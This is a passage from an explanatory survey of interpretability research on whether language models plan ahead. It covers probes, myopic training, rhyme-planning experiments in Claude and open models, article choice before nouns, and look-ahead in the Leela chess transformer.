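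They also found that asking a model for evidence can improve its answer. On their version of NoLiMa, they told models to list the relevant line numbers before answering. At lengths of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points, but it didn't help GPT-OSS-120B. The benefit may come from making the model locate the evidence before it answers, much as reciting does. But a correct answer doesn't show that a model has found all the evidence. When an answer depended on two lines, Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 64.6% of the time and the supporting one 21.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each of them at least 95% of the time.

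On the hardest tests, finding evidence is difficult to separate from using it. When models gave a wrong run of words in PredicateLongBench, even the first word was always wrong. This looks like a failure to find the right place, but a model can recognise that place only by comparing thousands of neighbouring words. In a StateBench item with swaps, no passage states the answer, so the model has to work through the changes to get it.

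## What would show that a model is planning?

Recall and planning can produce the same text, so evidence of planning has to come from inside the model. The weakest standard requires only that researchers can predict later text from the model's current activations. Stricter standards also require that the model uses that information, and that the information influences the words leading up to the later text.

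### Reading later text from present activations

Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model's activations at "in" already contain "York" as well as "New". In their best method, they trained an unrelated prompt to bring out the content of an activation vector, then copied a single vector into the same model as it processed that prompt. This recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on which tokens often follow each other. Accuracy reached 95% where the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90%.

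In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to guess the next paragraph from a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break. About 76% of the guesses were at least in a related subject area, compared with 51% when the model wrote from a blank prompt plus the first ten tokens of the real paragraph. However, the decoder recovered few details, and the information appeared late. In Gemma-2-9B, text decoded from just before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break itself.

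How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much these revealed about each later token. The codes for a grammar task mainly revealed the next few tokens, while those for a path-finding task stayed informative much further ahead.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict properties of a model's entire response from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes beat chance at predicting the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer that would follow an explanation, and whether an answer would be correct. Dong and colleagues treat this as sufficient evidence of "response planning".

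### Why a successful probe isn't enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at "6" could predict "8", "10" and "12", because the current number determines all of them. But the model only has to add two each time. It doesn't need to represent 12 in advance or choose any earlier number in order to reach it.

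Some of the results on whole responses could have a similar explanation. A request for an essay usually leads to a long answer, and a difficult question often leads to a wrong one. A probe could therefore predict an answer's length or correctness by detecting the type of request or the difficulty of the question, without detecting a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on Llama-3-8B predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the other prompt's animal appeared in under 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change. The information that the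 probes used at that position therefore rarely determined the choice of animal. A plan could still have remained at earlier positions, where the researchers didn't change the activations.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives three possible sources for a signal about the future. The activations may encode relations that hold in the environment the prompt describes, such as which paths connect in a maze. The model may be working out a possible future at that moment. Or a probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer from other clues. These can occur together, so Sion asks for separate evidence that the information is present, that the model computes it and that it influences the choice.

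Sion's own experiments show how hard it is to rule out explanations other than planning. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B the rules of a graph with two branches, A and B, and asked it to name the branch with the better reward. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state on the branch the model had rejected. Sion had to abandon the original target before testing because it corresponded to the smallest reward printed in the prompt in all 300 pilot graphs.

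With a new target, the probe was right about both graphs in a pair only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline using simple features of the text and the model's answer. But the probe also failed to identify labels printed in the prompt, so its low score revealed little about the model. An improved probe reached 69%, but there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one scored 82%.

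Sion's final design removed this shortcut. Each pair of graphs had the same correct choice, the same candidate states and identical activations for the two states the probe had to choose between. The graphs differed in which of these two states led to a reward on the rejected branch. A decoder that used only the information the graphs shared would give the same answer for both, so it could be right at most half the time. The new probe passed its checks on the chosen branch but scored 52.1% on the rejected one, which is consistent with chance. This exploratory result gives no evidence that the model represented the path it rejected, although a different probe might find some.

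### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even when a model uses earlier activations to produce a later word, it may not have computed them for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it may be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the information the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help later. For example, a model that recognises a text as French can use that to predict both the next word and the words after it.

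Training can produce pre-caching even though the loss scores each prediction separately. Later positions read from earlier ones through attention, so an error at a later position also changes how the model computes at earlier ones. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the model's weights as used at position i, the full gradient is:

gradient = Σⱼ Σᵢ≤ⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

In ordinary training, some gradient terms improve each position's own prediction, and others train a position to help later ones. Wu and colleagues remove the second kind in what they call myopic training. The model can still read earlier activations and benefit from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for one prediction that also help later ones. But it is no longer trained to pre-cache, which means computing features specifically to help later predictions. The resulting increase in loss, called the myopia gap, measures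 how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task in which pre-caching is very valuable. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and the model has to output:

- xₙ, if the switch is off
- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the switch is on

The model may need sin(10xₙ) at any of the next ten positions, but not at position n. A two-layer transformer can pre-cache these values by computing one sine per position in its first layer, then add up ten of them in its second. Without pre-caching, it has to compute all ten sines at once.

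When the switch was on 30% of the time, the normalised loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Ordinary training led to pre-caching even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about 90% of the stored sines would never be needed at that rate.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to either five or ten digits. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the longer padding lowered the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model improved to 99% with the longer padding, apparently because it used the extra positions to do part of the calculation in advance.

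In natural language, the gap was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. Without access to earlier positions, the loss was 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which suggests that most of this benefit came from breadcrumbs.

The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter more in larger models. But the researchers used sequences of only 64 tokens, which leave little room for long-range preparation. They also started from models that had already had ordinary training, so this comparison doesn't show what purely myopic training would produce at those sizes.

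Pre-caching also differs from planning. The model in the sine task stores numbers it might need later, without aiming for any particular output. Conversely, a model that has settled on "umbrella" can use that choice to write "an" instead of "a". The choice helps with the next token, so it could count as a breadcrumb even though it is part of a plan.

### A causal definition

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions:

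1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept at some point after the next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model continues the prompt "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and it may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the first condition holds. But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. If it still writes "is" after the removal, the second condition fails, and the model has only recalled the answer early without using it to choose "is".

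Backward planning is hard to test because many words suit more than one ending. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's stories, the model wrote "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" would suit many other animals. This is another reason they doubt the model planned the animal in advance. It also means their definition can't detect an early choice that requires no preparation.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, make the second condition easier to measure. They count backward planning as successful if the words before the goal make the goal more likely. To test this in poems, they remove the first line and the last word of the second line, then have the model fill in the missing word. If the model still produces the intended rhyme more often than chance, the remaining words made that rhyme more likely.

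### Planning or improvising

A model may plan one part of a text and improvise another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a partly automated way to tell these apart, and applied it to Gemma-2-2B. They look for features that meet two criteria:

- Future-token encoding: the feature promotes a token that the model will write later. The researchers check this by passing the feature's direction through the unembedding and looking at the highest-ranked tokens.
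- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning if it promotes a later token and affects the output well before that token appears. If it promotes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they count it as improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later token is already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

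The method was applied to 60 short programming tasks that the chat-trained version of the model could solve. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma after the list's name, a feature promoting "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, so the program didn't specify which item to sort by and failed its test.

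In other cases the model improvised, sometimes switching between planning and improvisation from one token to the next. It also improvised a rhyme for a prompt where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one. The base version, without chat training, matched the chat version on the improvised programs but did worse on the planned ones. Because the base version also showed some planning, Nainani and colleagues conclude that chat training refined an existing ability.

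These criteria are stricter than a probe, but a model that only makes a local choice can still meet them. Changing the next token often changes the rest of the text, and the later token may disappear for that reason alone. In the sorting example, suppressing a feature that merely favoured a comma over a bracket would also have removed the "1". The evidence for a plan therefore depends heavily on whether the feature represents "1" as a goal. A stronger test would replace the goal with a different one and check whether the model writes suitable words leading up to it.

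### Can a fixed amount of computation produce a plan?

Some researchers doubt that any such test could reveal genuine planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Planning can require searching through many possible sequences of actions. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step ones. A standard transformer runs the same layers for every token, and although attention uses more computation on longer inputs, it doesn't use more on an input of the same length that needs more search.

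In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that correct answers don't prove a model is planning, because it may get them from memory or from patterns in similar problems. In his view, an approximate shortcut is equivalent to reasoning only if the system can establish from first principles that its guess is correct.

Maar and colleagues accept that the constant-time argument applies to latent planning, but argue that models could still plan using simpler heuristics. People plan ahead when they speak, even though their general planning abilities are limited. Choosing a rhyme and leading up to it doesn't require an exhaustive search or a proof that the word is the best one.

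The two sides are partly using different definitions of planning. Kambhampati judges a system by how it justifies its solution, while Hanna and Ameisen look for a represented goal that shapes the steps towards it. A model could meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard and still plan badly. The constant-time argument limits the difficulty of the problems a model can reliably solve in one forward pass, but it doesn't rule out planning for a word a few tokens away.

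## Do language models settle on a later word before writing what leads to it?

Some models do, at least over short distances. Qwen-3 14B, for example, writes "an" instead of "a" because it already represents the word "accountant". The evidence for planning across a whole line of verse comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the open models researchers have tested keep the rhyme sound available but seem to use it only near the end of the line, which is closer to recall than to planning.

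### The rabbit couplet

Rhyme is a useful test because the end of the first line determines which sound should come several words later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

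Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated the features for the two words. Those features then raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", by activating features that usually come before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared and the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In this couplet, the early representation caused the last word and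 shaped the words before it, which are the two conditions for latent planning.

They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes, but both lead naturally to their last word. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

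The 70% figure measures how well Haiku can write towards a word that researchers have inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan.

### Steering open models towards another rhyme

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method that needs no transcoder, and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, for example, they:

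1. ran it on 85 first lines ending in each sound, and recorded the activations at the last word or at the line break
2. subtracted the average for "-ing" from the average for "-ight"
3. added 1.5 times this difference at the same position while the model completed a new "-ing" line.

After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". All but two of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and those two were base models that were poor at rhyming anyway.

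Maar and colleagues then applied their regeneration test, in which the model fills in the last word of the second line without seeing the first. For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They checked whether the model, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", still produced an "-ick" word more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often the model filled such gaps with words from other rhyme families.

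Every model beat chance, and lines written under steering favoured their new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

The regeneration test can't show how early the preparation starts, because "Enduring every" may favour "trick" even if the model wrote "And stood for years" without using the rhyme. Subject matter could also explain part of the result. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about stars, which favours "light" without any planning. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, although the steering vector may carry some subject matter too.

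The open models also seem to represent a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the word's probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Grammar offers a simpler test than poetry. To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article was "a" for 353 descriptions and "an" for 105.

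All the models chose "a" in over 80% of the cases that required it, but only the 14B model did the same for "an". The two smallest never chose "an". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters completed the description with the expected noun over 80% of the time, so an inability to produce the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures.

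In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the article, and activate other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this link across all five models. Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to override it.

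Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, simply because the two words are associated. They froze all the other features, so that only a direct effect could remain. The interventions then had much less effect, so most of the influence must pass through the intermediate features.

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. This was tested with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1", unlikely to be a stored phrase. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb. Smaller models could work out the number but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

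The ability doesn't extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and none chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for this choice, and changing them had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planned noun's features with those of another noun. The measure word changed to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the most responsive one.

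Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and, at the end of a question, steered models towards one of them. In all 23 models, this changed both the noun and the article before it. Steering was much weaker when the question strongly suggested the other noun, perhaps because the answer was represented at several positions and the researchers changed only one.

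The researchers also checked whether steering changes the answer or only the word before it. They told Gemma3 27B that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked how many were left. It normally answered "Now there are 3". Steering it towards "1" at the question mark made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" in the answer without steering, the model never wrote "1". So steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. But steering worked unusually well on this question. On average, it changed the number in no more than 9% of cases.

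These tests are good evidence of latent planning, but the plan covers very little text. The article, verb or measure word comes immediately before the word it depends on.

### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". Its second line for "Fury burns where calm once stayed" was "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the process usually went like this:

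1. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active.
3. These features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line and copy features for its rhyme sound, here "-ayed".
4. The copied features raise the scores of words that rhyme.

The features in step 2 control when the model rhymes. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted them near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words early. When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that these models had rhymed correctly before.

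To look for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the next line changed too, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than they did with ordinary random sampling.

But the new words didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model found a rhyme about equally often after either line. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning.

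They did find occasional signs of planning for short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes added a suitable phrase, such as "She saw a cat in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and led up to it.

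Gemma2 9B also attends to earlier text when it rhymes. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend throughout the second line to the last word of the first line and to the line break. However, the heads significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line.

To measure their contribution, Maar and colleagues looked at points where steering changed how a line continued. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally preferred "every trick", but with steering towards "-ain" it preferred "sun and rain". The score for "sun" minus the score for "every" was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. The researchers then turned steering off and replaced only the outputs of the two heads with those from the steered run, which gave 4.61. The share of the steering effect that the heads carried was therefore:

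(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89

Across the four couplets analysed, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. Later MLP layers turn the copied rhyme into predictions of particular words. In this example, the model does some planning, because it chooses "sun and" to lead up to "rain". But the planning covers only the last few words and starts with a lookup.

### Is the rhyme stored at the line break?

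If a model prepares its rhyme before starting the second line, the line break is a natural place to store it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at different positions. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break clearly did better than probes at the first word of the second line, even though the line break is further from the rhyme. The difference grew with size in Gemma-3, from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the difference could have been due to chance.

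As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. Accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the probes predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, so not all text produces the signal found there.

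The control doesn't show that the signal is a plan, though. The line break can attend to the word just before it, so its activations may contain information about that word's sound. A probe could use that information to predict the rhyme even if the model never uses the line break's activations to produce it.

Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching. They took five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at one position with those from the other line and counted how often the model's rhyme changed to match. The table shows the results when they replaced the activations in every layer:

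| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. With only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that peak is 48% to 78%.

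They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend almost entirely from the line break to the last word. Patching any single head had no effect. But when the researchers changed only the rhyme information that passed through all five, the rhyme changed 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

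Maar and colleagues had found the same pattern with steering. All the models they tested responded to steering at the last word, but only Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, responded strongly at the line break. Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when attention to either position alone was blocked, but not when both were blocked, so the line break seems to hold a second copy of the rhyme information. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for "-ight" rhymes was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, where no rhyme has to follow.

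Smaller models don't seem to use the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that later layers don't correct. In one test, a poem's third line ended in "about", and the fourth stopped at "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected one for "around", changing one token position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the change was made at the last token, where it rose to 0.457.

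The first version of the paper described this as a replication of the planning site in Haiku. The corrected version, from July 2026, states that the injection works at the last token of the prompt and that the line break has no causal effect in these models. A feature injected at the last token can work just by raising the score of the next word, so the result is as compatible with improvisation as with planning.

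That prompt was missing only the rhyme, so the model had no line to plan. A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), steered small models at the line break and then had them write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme didn't change.

This test may have used the wrong features, because Jacopin selected them for promoting a particular word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a rhyme. Jacopin therefore also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and Jacopin treats the results as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not as a refutation of it.

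### How recall can look like planning

A model could pass several of the tests above by recall alone. It would not use the rhyme until the last word of the second line, when it would attend back to "brick" and produce a word that rhymes with it. A probe at "brick" could predict the rhyme, because the word's sound narrows down the possible endings. Steering the activations at "brick" towards "-ain" would change the rhyme, because the later lookup would find "-ain" there. Patching would work for the same reason.

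Changing the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line doesn't show that the model has planned the second line, because it is much like editing the first line itself. Finding the rhyme at the line break doesn't show planning either, because a model could copy the sound there and not use it until the end of the second line. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their patching results show where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme, but not whether the model uses it to choose earlier words.

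The results on the words in between distinguish planning from recall, but Maar and colleagues seem to contradict Hanna and Ameisen on them. Both studied Qwen3 models but tested these words differently. In Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, the model is given only the second line, so even a slight preference for the right rhyme can show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word. With such a strong signal, the model may produce a rhyme after almost any line, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it.

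Both results could therefore be correct. The last few words may make the rhyme more likely, as "sun and" makes "rain" more likely, while the rest of the line does little to prepare for it. The Haiku experiments are harder to explain this way, because the features represented particular words as well as a sound, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the sentence from its fourth word on. Haiku may be more capable than the open models, but the studies also used different tools, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

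### The same couplet in a newer Claude model

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, re-examined the rabbit couplet using Claude Opus 4.6. Their method uses two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstructed activation match the original.

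At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers tested this one by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They used the difference between the two activations to steer Opus 4.6 at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common last words, although the steering worked only about half the time.

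This is causal evidence that a newer Claude model also represents a possible last word at the line break, but weaker evidence that the model writes towards that word. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which differs from the original only in its last two words. Others were awkward, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more in a different layer or be spread over several tokens.

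The couplet, which Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025, may also have been in Opus 4.6's training data. If so, "rabbit" could be active at the line break because the model memorized how the couplet ends. Testing newly written couplets would rule this out.

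## Do transformers look ahead in games and path-finding?

A line of verse can end well in many ways, so it is hard to check whether a model was writing towards a particular word. But some chess puzzles have only one winning sequence of moves, and a tree has only one path between two points, so researchers know the right plan and can look for it inside the network.

Researchers have found transformers that look ahead in both games and path-finding. A strong chess network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose its next move, and a small transformer finds paths through trees by working back from the goal. But both networks learned from tasks that reward looking ahead, which predicting ordinary text seldom does.

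### A later move inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally pairs its network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers studied the network, a transformer, without this search. It picks a move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the website Lichess.

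The transformer has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It has no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores later moves at the squares those moves involve.

The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though White doesn't use h4 until its second move.

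To test this, they altered each board slightly, choosing a change that had a large effect on the network but little on the weaker version. They then ran the network on the original board and patched in the altered board's activations, one square and one layer at a time. Patching the landing square of the player's second move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons.

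The twelfth attention head in layer 12 carries information from the later move back to the earlier one. In the example, it would attend from g6 to h4. Removing this one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what a later move would achieve. Each head's attention follows the moves of one type of piece, and Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the second move's landing square, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

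Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that scores pairs of squares much as an attention head matches queries with keys. It predicted the player's second move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence that a later move influences the choice of an earlier one, which is the harder half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. The other half doesn't quite apply, because Leela receives each new position as a separate input and works out its second move from scratch. The tests covered only hard puzzles that Leela solves, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

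### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the player's third and fourth moves. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. The signal weakens for later moves, and a probe for the fourth move had low accuracy, though higher than a probe on a random network.

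The signal's strength also depends on the kind of puzzle. A later move mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, as in a sacrifice, and the player then moved somewhere else. It mattered least when the player landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. These patterns had similar effects whether they came early or late in the sequence, which suggests the network reuses the same mechanism for different moves.

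Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Disrupting the second move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as expected if it compares the first moves by what follows them. Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain the results.

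Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, compared the two moves that a newer version of Leela rated highest. They listed the 100 features that most affected each move, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features. When the network rated one move much higher than the others, the overlap fell to 1.6%, or about three features.

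Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel. However, the output layer scores each move from its own two squares, which may encourage this separation whether or not the network looks ahead. The overlap also doesn't measure how many moves ahead each evaluation goes.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the solution appeared at a middle layer but not in the final output.

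Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these unsolved puzzles and still found the same patterns of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

The late layers seem to suppress the solution because it looks risky. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved without steering.

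Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing a feature that detected White's pawn near its king raised that probability to 90.6%. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead.

### Why tracking the board isn't planning

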